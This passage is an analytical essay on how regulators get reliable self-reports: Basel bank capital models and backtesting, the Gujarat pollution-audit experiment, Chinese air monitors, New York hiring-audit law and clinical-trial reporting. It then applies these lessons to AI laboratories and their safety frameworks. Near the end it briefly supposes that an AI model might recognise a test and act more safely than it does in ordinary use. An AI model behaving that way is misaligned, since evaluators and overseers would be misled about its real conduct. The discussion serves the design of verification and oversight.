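| Floor on models, 2017 | A limit on how far models can reduce the requirement | Evidence that banks' models disagreed about the same assets |

Under Basel I, regulators put each asset into a category with a fixed risk weight. An ordinary company loan had a weight of 100%, so a $100 loan required $8 of capital. A mortgage had a weight of 50%, so a $100 mortgage required $4. But a $100 loan to a struggling company required the same $8 as a loan to a very safe company, and the struggling company paid more interest.

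Regulators let banks use their own models partly as a concession to the industry. Banks had criticised the Basel Committee's 1993 plan for trading risk as inflexible, according to FX Markets' *Basle Committee Revises Market-Risk Proposals Allowing Use Of Banks' Risk-Measurement Models*. Basel II extended this permission to loans. Regulators set the formulas so that a bank using models would need slightly less capital on average, to compensate it for the cost of building the models.

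The committee's *High-level summary of Basel III reforms* (2017) presents Basel III as a response to weaknesses in the rules before the crisis. That tightening followed a disaster, much as INPO and many of the NRC's rules followed Three Mile Island. The 2017 floor is closer to how a ratchet is supposed to work, because it came after a published measurement. In 2013 the committee published the results of an exercise in which 32 large banks rated the same borrowers. The differences between their ratings could move a reported capital ratio of 10% by as much as two percentage points in either direction.

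Under the floor, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard method would give, according to ISLA, a trade association for securities lending. If the standard method gives $100 billion and the bank's models give $50 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. With a capital requirement of 8% of risk-weighted assets, it must then hold $5.8 billion in capital instead of $4 billion.

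Euromoney's *Banks breathe a little sigh of relief as Basel III is completed* described the floor as perhaps the most contentious part of the package and the final terms as milder than many had expected. The European Union began phasing in the floor at 50% in 2025 and plans to reach 72.5% in 2030, thirteen years after the agreement.

### The 1996 backtest

A bank that uses a model for trading risk makes a daily forecast called value at risk. It might report that it expects to lose more than $10 million on only 1% of trading days. If it loses $12 million the next day, that is a breach. Each quarter, supervisors count the breaches over the past 250 trading days, about a year. This comparison of past forecasts with actual results is called backtesting.

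The forecast also determines how much capital the bank must hold. Banks usually convert the one-day figure into a ten-day figure by multiplying it by the square root of 10, which turns $10 million into about $31.6 million. They then multiply the result by at least three, which brings the requirement to about $95 million or more. Too many breaches raise the multiplier.

The following table combines the multipliers in the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) with its probabilities for two models. Losses exceed the accurate model's forecast on 1% of days and the other model's on 2%.

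| Breaches in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance with a 1% breach rate | Chance with a 2% breach rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–4 | Green | 3.00 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 6.7% | 17.7% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 2.7% | 14.8% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.0% | 10.5% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% |

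If breaches are independent of one another, the chance of exactly *k* of them in 250 days is

C(250, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(250 − *k*),

where *p* is the true breach rate and C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. For an accurate model, *p* is 0.01 and the expected number of breaches is 2.5. The chance of none at all is 0.99^250, or 8.1%. Adding the chances of one, two, three and four breaches brings the total to 89.2%. An honest bank therefore has a 10.8% chance of leaving the green zone through bad luck, and almost all of that is a chance of landing in yellow. With *p* at 0.02, the expected number is five, but the model still stays in green 43.9% of the time.

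The committee chose three zones because no single cut-off would catch most bad models without also flagging many good ones. In the yellow zone, supervisors presume that the multiplier should rise, but the bank can try to show that its model is sound. In the red zone, the multiplier is meant to rise automatically except in extraordinary circumstances, and in severe cases supervisors can forbid the bank to use the model.

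The extra capital is a weak deterrent on its own. If trading results follow a normal distribution, a bank that understates its risk by about 12% doubles its breach rate. Using the table's figures and assuming supervisors apply every increase, its multiplier would average 3.32, compared with 3.05 for an honest bank. But because the multiplier applies to a risk figure that is 12% too low, the bank would still need about 4% less capital on average. It would also get the saving immediately, while any penalty would come later. The main deterrents therefore have to be closer supervision and the threat of losing permission to use its own model.

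A longer record would make the test much better at detecting models that understate risk. Over 1,000 trading days, with the green zone defined in the same way, a model with twice the proper breach rate would stay in the green zone only about 10% of the time. But supervisors would have to wait four years, and a bank can fail much sooner. Assuming that breaches are independent is also generous, because they tend to cluster when markets are volatile.

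Despite these limits, the backtest makes a self-reported number unusually hard to fake, because the bank has to commit to its forecast before the market produces the result and can't easily change either afterwards. The current rules keep this method and also test individual trading desks, as the committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* describes. Testing each desk makes it harder for good results on one to hide a bad model on another.

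### Trading risk when capital is short

Economists can also use the backtest to detect understated risk without knowing what a bank owns. A bank that makes bigger bets should report a higher value at risk, but its losses should still exceed the forecast on only one day in 100. If losses exceed the forecast more often when a bank has a reason to hold less capital, the bank may be understating its risk.

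Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, looked for this pattern in 497 quarterly observations from 2002 to 2013, covering 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. They compared each bank with its own average and removed changes that affected all banks in a given quarter. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more breaches during that quarter, an increase of more than twice the average of 0.54.

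An accurate model should produce about 0.63 breaches in a quarter of 63 trading days. The banks averaged 0.09 per quarter in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 in 2010–2013. Their forecasts were, if anything, too cautious in calm years, but they became unreliable during the crisis, when regulators most needed them.

Some banks may instead have been badly prepared for the crisis, so that their models failed at the same time as losses reduced their capital. To separate this from deliberate underreporting, Begley and colleagues used the boundary between the green and yellow zones. A bank with four breaches has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, while a bank already in yellow has attracted scrutiny and has less to lose from another. Banks just above the boundary had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it.

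This evidence is good but not conclusive, because banks just above the line had also had more recent breaches and may have had somewhat worse models. The main result held when the researchers controlled for earlier breaches. It was also stronger at banks where trading was a larger part of the business and at banks whose shares had recently done badly, which makes new capital harder to raise. Reported risk followed past market volatility less closely at banks with little equity, so the choice of volatility figures may be one way these banks lowered their forecasts.

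### German loan models

Loan models are much harder to check than trading models. In a study of German banks, the typical borrower had an estimated 0.38% chance of defaulting within a year, so a bank should expect about four defaults among 1,000 such borrowers. If the bank reported 0.28% instead, it would predict about three, and one year's defaults could hardly show which figure was right.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig 2021, later published in the *Journal of Finance*) uses the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 adopted models under Basel II, and these banks held about half the loans. They had to obtain approval for one portfolio at a time, so for several years each bank had some loans whose capital requirement depended on its own estimates and others whose requirement did not. The bank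 had to estimate the chance of default for both kinds of loan.

This made it possible to compare banks that lent to the same company in the same year. One bank's estimate affected its capital requirement, while the other's did not yet, because its loan was still waiting for approval. Both banks were estimating the company's chance of default, so their estimates should have been about the same. But the estimates that affected capital were 22–29% lower, which reduced the capital requirement by about 12.5–17.5%.

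Poor forecasting alone does not explain the gap well. Banks charged higher interest on the loans under the new system, so they seem to have known these loans were risky. They underestimated defaults most where lower estimates saved the most capital, and banks with little capital to spare reported lower default estimates than other banks did for the same company. If regulators had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, or 76% more.

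The worst underestimates were for loans that banks made after the reform, once lending staff knew that a low estimate would save capital. Estimates for existing loans did not suddenly fall when those loans moved to the new system, and Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. Banks also underestimated risk more under the version of Basel II that let them estimate more of the inputs themselves. These findings are a good example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

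The reform also helped the biggest banks grow. Those that adopted models increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that kept the standard method. Some of that lending may have been useful, since Basel II was supposed to make safe loans cheaper. The study did not weigh this benefit against the extra risk.

American data show a similar pattern. Large loans often come from a syndicate, a group of banks that lend together to one borrower. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that members with less capital reported lower risk than other members of the same syndicate.

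### Accounting standards with and without enforcement

Banks' risk reports suffered because capital requirements depended on them, but a report can also be unhelpful because nobody enforces the standard behind it. The European Union required its listed companies to adopt International Financial Reporting Standards from 2005, and many other countries did the same around that time. Early studies found that shares in many of these companies then became easier to trade. Investors can trade more cheaply when they trust a company's accounts, because they worry less that the other party knows something they don't.

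Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013), in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, asked whether the new accounting standards had caused the fall in trading costs. They surveyed regulators, accountants and academics to find out when 56 countries had made substantial changes to enforcement between 2001 and 2009, for example by creating a new agency or starting to review accounts without waiting for a complaint. They then compared those dates with quarterly changes in trading costs.

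The gains were concentrated in five European countries that had strengthened enforcement at about the same time: Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. Liquidity, the ease of buying and selling shares, rose there by 18–23%. Countries that adopted the standards without changing enforcement showed little sign of improvement, even where the legal system was strong.

Two further comparisons help separate the effect of enforcement from that of the standards. Some companies had already adopted the standards voluntarily, so the mandate changed little for them, but their shares also became easier to trade in the countries with new enforcement. Japan strengthened enforcement in 2005 without adopting the standards, and shares there became easier to trade too.

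Countries do not change enforcement at random, and Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that other reforms at the time, such as new rules for auditors, could explain part of their results. Barth and Israeli (2013), in *Disentangling mandatory IFRS reporting and changes in enforcement*, read the same results as evidence that both the standards and the enforcement mattered. That may be right, since inspectors need some standard to enforce. Still, the study by Christensen and colleagues gives little reason to expect much from a new reporting duty if nobody strengthens the checks on it.

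### The American stress tests

In early 2009 investors did not know which American banks could survive the financial crisis. The Federal Reserve and other regulators estimated how 19 of the largest would fare in a deeper recession and published each bank's results in May. They projected losses of about $600 billion over two years and told ten of the banks to raise a total of about $75 billion. The Treasury promised to provide the capital if private investors would not.

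Many economists credit the published results with calming the markets. The Treasury's promise probably helped too, because investors had less to fear from bad news about a bank if the Treasury had agreed to cover its capital shortfall.

Congress made the tests annual in 2010. Banks supply the data, but the Fed runs its own models, so a bank can't improve its result by choosing more optimistic assumptions, as it could with Basel II's loan models.

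Since 2020, stress test results have directly set part of a large bank's capital requirement. If a bank's capital is 12% of risk-weighted assets and the Fed projects a fall to 9% in the imaginary recession, its stress capital buffer is those 3 percentage points plus a year of planned dividends, say 0.5 points. Adding Basel III's basic minimum of 4.5% gives a requirement of 8%. The largest banks also face a surcharge.

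### The 2018 law and Silicon Valley Bank

In 2018 Congress raised the threshold for automatically applying the strictest rules from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Mid-sized banks had argued that the rules cost them too much and that their failure would not endanger the financial system. Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), had made that case to the Senate in 2015. The Fed could still apply stricter rules to banks with more than $100 billion, but in 2019 it loosened many of the requirements for these banks and moved them to a stress test every two years.

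SVB, which served technology startups, grew quickly and had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term government and mortgage bonds when interest rates were low. As rates rose, the market value of the bonds fell. By the end of 2022, SVB's unrealised losses on bonds it said it would hold until they matured were about $15 billion, almost as much as its equity.

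SVB still reported healthy capital of 12% of risk-weighted assets, and it did not need to lie to do so. The bonds had low or zero risk weights because the borrowers were almost certain to repay, and accounting rules let a bank value bonds at cost if it intends to hold them to maturity.

Other banks used this treatment too. *Book Value Risk Management of Banks* (2024) found that American banks reclassified $1 trillion of securities to protect their reported capital as rates rose. They made little use of derivatives to hedge the actual losses, and the banks most vulnerable to a run reduced the hedges they had.

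On 8 March 2023 SVB announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and were trying to withdraw another $100 billion when regulators closed the bank on 10 March. The government then guaranteed all of SVB's deposits on the grounds that its failure threatened the financial system.

The Fed published its own review in April 2023, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. The review blamed SVB's managers first, but it also found that Fed supervisors had not understood how vulnerable the bank was becoming and had done too little about the problems they did find. SVB had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks had.

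Barr also blamed the changes of 2018 and 2019, which he said had lowered standards and made supervisors less assertive. The strongest evidence for this concerns liquidity, a bank's ability to meet withdrawals. The review estimated that under the earlier rules, SVB's liquid assets would have been about 9% short of the requirement in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. Michelle Bowman, another Fed governor, objected that Barr had overseen the review alone and that no other governor had helped write it.

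The lack of a stress test probably mattered less. SVB's first was not due until 2024, but an earlier one might well have given the bank a good result, because the Fed's main scenarios in 2022 and 2023 assumed that interest rates would fall in a recession. Falling rates would have raised the value of SVB's bonds.

### Loosening in 2025–2026

SVB's failure briefly pushed American regulators towards requiring more capital. In July 2023 they proposed their version of the final Basel III reforms, which they estimated would raise large banks' requirements by about 16%. Banks campaigned hard against the plan, and in 2024 Barr offered to cut the increase for the largest banks to about 9%. The plan still did not become law. In March 2026 the Fed and two other agencies replaced it with three new proposals, according to R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*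 (2026), which supports the change.

Banks generally argue that requiring too much capital makes loans more expensive and drives business to lenders with fewer rules. Wiener (2026), in *New Basel endgame rules will make banks competitive in mortgages again*, argues that the revised proposal would improve the returns on mortgage lending and bring banks back to a market they had neglected. That could help borrowers, but lower capital requirements leave banks with less capital to absorb losses if house prices fall.

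Regulators had already loosened the leverage rule for the largest banks in November 2025. The rule ignores risk weights and requires the same capital for a Treasury bond as for a risky loan. Its critics think it discourages banks from trading Treasuries, which can make trouble in that market worse. Its defenders value it because risk weights are sometimes wrong, as they recently were for SVB's bonds. The agencies estimated that the change would reduce capital requirements by less than 2% at the parent companies and by much more at the banks they own.

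In the Fed's June 2026 stress test, large banks' combined capital fell less in the hypothetical recession than in any round since the 2020 reform, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*. The Fed writes a new scenario every year, so a smaller fall can reflect safer banks or a milder scenario. The Fed left the buffers unchanged while it considered how to redesign the tests.

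On 30 September the Fed's board voted six to one to approve the new stress test design. Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, describes two main changes. The Fed will invite public comment on its models and scenarios every year, and it will average each bank's results over two years. The averaging will start in 2028, according to 鲍's Chinese news report, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*.

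The Fed expects the changes to cut the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing the overall level. But averaging will slow the increase in requirements for a bank that gets into trouble. If the projected fall in its capital rises from 3 points one year to 5 the next, the Fed will use 4, giving the bank an extra year to meet the full increase. A bank that has reduced its risk will also wait a year for the full benefit.

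Bowman, now vice chair for supervision, argues that openness makes the Fed more accountable and its stress-test models more accurate. In a September speech, summarised in 金融界's *美联储拟公开压力测试模型与计算公式，资本缓冲改用近两次测试均值* (2026), she described plans to publish the models' equations, coefficients and known limitations. Industry groups sued the Fed in December 2024 for more say over the tests. Their complaint was reasonable, since the Fed was setting a binding capital requirement with formulas that banks could not see or challenge.

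But banks can also use the equations to find risks the Fed underestimates. Suppose the Fed's model predicts losses of 5% on all loans of a certain type, but the riskiest of them would lose 12%. A bank could hold more of the riskiest loans and earn the higher interest without needing more capital for them. Basel I's categories had the same weakness. In a theoretical study, Zhao (2023) found that neither secrecy nor disclosure is always best. Publishing a model helps banks understand how their assets would perform in a downturn, but it also encourages banks with bad assets to manipulate their reports.

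Barr cast the only vote against the changes, warning that they would significantly weaken the tests and the banks' ability to withstand a crisis. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official at the advocacy group Better Markets, would stop using the tests to set capital altogether. He thinks they have become hollow and would work better as a flexible way for supervisors to find weaknesses. That would make the tests harder to game but would also remove a requirement that banks can't negotiate away in private. SVB's supervisors had flexibility and found many of the bank's weaknesses, but failed to get them fixed in time.

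## Field evidence on when reports are truthful

German banks underestimated defaults most where a low estimate saved them the most capital. Economists have tested whether better incentives make reports like these more truthful. The most convincing test was an experiment with polluting factories in India.

### When a false report pays

Suppose a company gains *G* by filing a false report instead of a true one. The chance that somebody catches it is *p*, and it then pays a penalty *F*, which includes lost business as well as fines. If the company keeps the gain either way and cares only about money, a false report pays when

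*G* > *p* × *F*.

Suppose a factory could file a false report to avoid spending $2 million on filters needed to meet a pollution limit. With a 10% chance of detection and a $5 million penalty, the expected penalty is $500,000, well below the $2 million saved. The regulator could make lying unprofitable by raising the chance of detection alone above 40% or the penalty alone above $20 million. Doubling both would bring the expected penalty to $2 million, the break-even point.

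The same terms define cheap assurance and a reliable record exactly. If an honest report costs a clean factory *c* to prepare, a dirty factory can file the same report at an expected cost of about *c* + *pF*. The report is cheap assurance when *pF* is close to zero, because both factories then pay about the same. It is a reliable record when outsiders can check it and *pF* is greater than *G*, even for the factory with the most to gain from lying. Between these points, lying has an expected cost but is still profitable, as it is for the factory above.

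A company can also file nothing. It has a reason to do so when an honest report would cost it more than the expected penalty for not filing. If a law punishes false reports heavily but missing reports lightly, companies will tend not to file.

Hiring an outside auditor does not ensure truthful reports if the auditor has the same incentives as the client. An auditor whom the factory chooses and pays can expect to be hired again after a favourable report.

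### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Most of these plants hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The formal safeguards are strong. An audit firm may not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off auditors who file false reports.

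The system worked badly anyway. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, according to Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them, and the industry then went to court to abolish the audits because the regulator did not follow up on them.

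With the regulator's cooperation, the researchers studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for two years, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
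3. Staff from engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some of the plants that had hired their own auditors. This let the researchers compare reported pollution with real pollution under both systems.

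The clearest example is particulate matter, the soot and dust from a plant's boiler, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors hired by the plants reported that 93% were within the limit, with most readings bunched between 75% and 100% of it. The re-checks were widely spread, and 59% were above the limit. Honest readings could also bunch just below the limit, since a plant might save money by cleaning its smoke only as much as the law requires, but then the re-checks would have been bunched there too.

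| | Plant hires the auditor | New rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditors' particulate readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of "compliant" readings over re-checks, all pollutants | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The last row measures false reports of compliance, which fell by 81%. Some misreporting survived, as the gap between 39% and 14% suggests.

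The new rules changed how the same audit firms reported, rather than replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. In the second year, 15 firms worked under both the old and new rules at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also affect the estimate. Capping the top 1% of readings nearly halves it, though Duflo and colleagues had good reason to think those readings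 were genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants did nearly all the cleaning up. This is probably because accurate reports raised *p* for every plant, but only the worst polluters faced a large *F*. According to its files, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant was up to one and a half times over the limit, but in more than 70% when a plant was over ten times the limit.

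The new rules did not get more plants to report. Around three in ten filed no audit under either system, often claiming that the requirement did not apply to them.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped just when the accuracy bonus began, which is some separate evidence that the bonus had an effect. The test lasted only two years, and they warn that re-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

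### Why more inspections did little

In the same period the team tested a simpler idea, sending government inspectors more often. The regulator doubled the inspection rate at randomly chosen plants and timed the extra visits at random, but those plants complied only slightly more than the others (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*).

Their preferred explanation is that the extra inspections were poorly targeted. When the regulator chooses which plants to inspect, it visits half of them less than once a year and may visit the ones it expects to be dirtiest ten times. The extra visits were random and found fewer extreme violators. In the team's simulations, inspections the regulator targeted cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The regulator's leniency towards ordinary violators probably mattered too, since detecting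 a violation changes little if no serious penalty follows.

So random assignment helped in one experiment and wasted effort in the other. Assigning auditors at random stops plants from choosing a lenient one, and random re-checks give an unbiased estimate of how many reports are false. But an inspector trying to catch the worst offenders does better by visiting the plants they suspect.

The Gujarat regulator later adopted most of the package. In 2012 its leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks by academic auditors, and the changes took effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds impact evaluations. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither plants nor officials can influence the choice. This is a rare case of measured results leading directly to a stricter rule, though even here the rule took three years to take effect.

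### Automatic monitors in Chinese cities

Chinese local officials used to collect air pollution readings and pass them to the central government, which judged the officials partly on those figures. In 2012 the central government began connecting monitoring stations to a network that transmitted readings in real time. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings just before and after each city joined.

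Greenstone and colleagues used data from 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10, particles small enough to inhale, immediately rose by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the later average. Satellite measurements showed no change in the air at that time, and the stations kept using the same equipment and method to measure PM10, according to an earlier version of the paper. But local officials now had less opportunity to leave out bad days or write down a lower number. The central government could also compare neighbouring stations and investigate when their readings disagreed.

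Cheating is a more convincing explanation than a technical fault. PM10 determined a city's official pollution index more than 90% of the time, so officials gained little by changing the figures for other pollutants. Consistent with this, reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6%, and sulphur dioxide showed no clear change. Among 74 cities with good enough data to study individually, 33 showed statistically clear underreporting, which tended to be worse in poorer and more polluted cities.

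The dates were not random, and cities could join before their deadline, perhaps in a season when the air was cleaner. But the jump was larger, at 57 micrograms, in the 84 cities that joined exactly on the deadline. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the results and found that they held up under different ways of accounting for the weather. This is about as strong as evidence on reporting gets without a randomised experiment.

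The false figures harmed the public as well as misleading the central government. Online searches for face masks tripled once a city joined the network. Publicity about pollution increased at the same time, so better data may not explain the whole increase in searches.

People can still fool automatic monitors, and the Chinese press has reported some spraying water in front of them. But this takes more effort than changing a number in a spreadsheet, and comparison with a neighbouring station may reveal it.

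Reliable readings also make other rules possible. In Surat, 344 factories had devices that sent live emissions readings to the regulator. Researchers randomly assigned half to a new market in pollution permits, and J-PAL reports that those factories cut emissions by 20–30% compared with the rest. Both groups had the devices, so the difference came from the market, which relied on the readings.

### Bias audits in New York

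New York City requires companies to publish information about hiring software but has done little checking. Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which the city began enforcing in July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must get a bias audit every year, post a summary of the results, and tell candidates that they use the tool.

The main published measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If software passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The city sets no minimum, so an employer can satisfy this law with a very low ratio, though other laws still forbid discrimination. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also let auditors decide how to get access to the software and what evidence to collect. Employers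 choose and pay the auditor, much as plants did in Gujarat before the reform.

Very few audits appeared under New York City's law. In September 2023, Fleischer-Black could find audit results from only five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*). *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of nineteen audits in the law's first six months. For "Null Compliance" (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and the students found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates.

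Wright and colleagues could not say how many of the companies that posted nothing were breaking the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its software does. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a company that posts nothing uses no such tool, has read the definition in its own favour, or is ignoring the law. The researchers called this "null compliance".

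City officials' own reviews were not much better. The state comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. City staff had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found 17 possible violations, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

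City officials had particular trouble spotting violations by employers that disclosed nothing, according to the comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Complaints were unlikely to reveal these violations, because applicants often did not know that software had screened them.

The fines reach $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so a year of daily use could cost more than $500,000. But if the chance of a fine were one in a thousand, the expected cost would be about $550, probably less than the price of the audit.

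The city agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Illinois relies less on published audits. Amendments in force there since January 2026 ban discriminatory uses of AI in employment and require notice to workers (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). This approach addresses the harm directly, but someone still has to detect the discrimination.

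### Missing clinical trial results

A 2007 US law requires sponsors to register most trials of drugs and medical devices in a public database, except the earliest safety studies. Sponsors must generally post the results within a year of collecting the last of the main data. Because the trials are registered, anyone can see which sponsors have overdue results.

In "Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov" (2020), Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre measured how often sponsors posted trial results as the law requires. Detailed rules that took effect in 2017 required results for 4,209 of the trials they found. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of these, and either on time or late for 64%. Drug and device companies did better than universities and other sponsors outside industry and government.

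The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 for each day its trial results are late. When DeVito and colleagues published their study, the FDA had never fined one. It issued its first formal notice of noncompliance in April 2021. A 2022 audit by the US health department's inspector general found late or missing results for 37 of the 72 trials it examined, all funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). NIH had continued to fund some of the researchers responsible.

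Reporting laws may have some effect even without fines. Sponsors eventually posted almost two thirds of the results, and the public list of overdue trials probably embarrassed some into doing so. But a large minority could openly ignore their legal duty. DeVito and colleagues counted only whether results appeared, so their figures do not measure accuracy.

### Conditions for a reliable record

Taken together, the evidence supports some conditions much more strongly than others:

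| Condition | Main evidence | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company does not choose or directly pay its checker | Gujarat audits | Randomised experiment, but only as part of a package |
| Somebody independent re-checks a random sample | Gujarat audits | Randomised experiment, but only as part of the same package |
| The checker earns more for accuracy | Reports after the Gujarat bonus began | Suggestive comparison over time |
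| Raw data reach the regulator before anyone can edit them | Chinese monitors | Strong natural experiment |
| Violations bring penalties that the regulator really uses | Dirtiest Gujarat plants, hiring audits, clinical trials | Consistent, but no experiment varied the penalty |
| The law defines the measure and who must report | New York hiring audits | Plausible |
| People who report mistakes honestly have some protection | Aviation incident reports | Plausible, with no comparison group |

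Some of these depend on others. A re-check is much less informative if the definition lets each party choose its own test, or if nobody kept the original data. Paying auditors more would do little by itself, since they could keep the money and go on inventing readings. Penalties can also conflict with protecting people who report candidly. Aviation handles this by protecting people who promptly report honest mistakes, while leaving deliberate violations open to punishment.

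A regulator also needs to know who should have reported. The trial register provides that information, and a register of hiring software might have done the same in New York. Neither case tests the idea directly, but without such a list nobody can tell whether those who didn't report were breaking the rule or weren't covered by it.

### From smoke to AI laboratories

The incentives carry over to AI laboratories more easily than the measurements do. Chemists who sample the same outlet should get similar results, but evaluators can get very different results from the same AI model if they give it different instructions or amounts of computing time. A re-check would therefore need a precisely specified test and the original prompts and outputs.

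One advantage of AI here is that a developer can keep an exact copy of a model and let someone else repeat the test, whereas nobody can take a second sample of last month's smoke.

Plants in Gujarat knew in advance when the auditor was coming, so they could run their filters that day. A model that recognises a test might likewise act more safely than it does in ordinary use. Re-checkers in Gujarat came unannounced, but evaluators cannot always hide a test from a capable model, so they may also need records of how it behaves in ordinary use.

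The Chinese evidence applies best to facts that machines can log, such as how much computing power a training run used. Automatic logs would make it harder to change the figure later, though a company could still move work to machines that aren't logged. The logs would help much less with judgements, such as whether a model's safeguards are adequate.

Random assignment would be harder as well, because few organisations can evaluate the most capable models, whereas the Gujarat experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year. Evaluators also need time to learn a company's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors to complicated businesses for longer than a year. A regulator could assign an evaluator to one laboratory for a fixed term and pay the evaluator from a levy on all laboratories. This would be a bigger change than placing evaluators inside AI companies by agreement.

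A false report could also be worth far more to an AI company than to a textile mill. Suppose an honest report would delay a new model by two months and cost the company $500 million. A $10 million fine would not deter a lie even if the company were certain to be caught. The penalty would have to exceed the gain, and fines tied to revenue or the power to stop a release might achieve that.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report their training runs, safety tests, incidents and near misses to government. Other developers and independent experts would receive the safety information but not commercially sensitive details. Developers would receive each other's reports only if they contributed their own. That gives companies a reason to take part, but unless somebody checked the contents, a company could contribute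 a vague or flattering report and still learn from more honest ones.

Missing reports should be less of a problem with frontier developers than with New York's employers, because the developers are few and easy to identify. There are too few of them for an experiment like the one in Gujarat, but each company makes many claims about its models, and a regulator could re-check a random sample of those claims and publish how many failed.

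## AI companies' own safety policies and outside review

Several frontier developers wrote their own safety rules before any law set out what they had to report. These rules, called safety frameworks, are published policies on how a developer assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. Every version is public, so outsiders can follow what happened to each promise.

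### If-then commitments

The early frameworks relied on if-then commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company will hold it back until certain safeguards are in place. The company itself decides whether these conditions have been met.

A primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, works through an example about chemical and biological weapons:

1. The company chooses a tripwire, such as the ability to coach someone well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon.
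2. It sets the safeguards. Determined users must reliably fail to get this coaching, and terrorists must be very unlikely to obtain the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights could undo the model's training to refuse.
3. It tests its models for signs that the tripwire is near.
4. If a model reaches the tripwire before the safeguards are ready, the company does not release the model or even store it.

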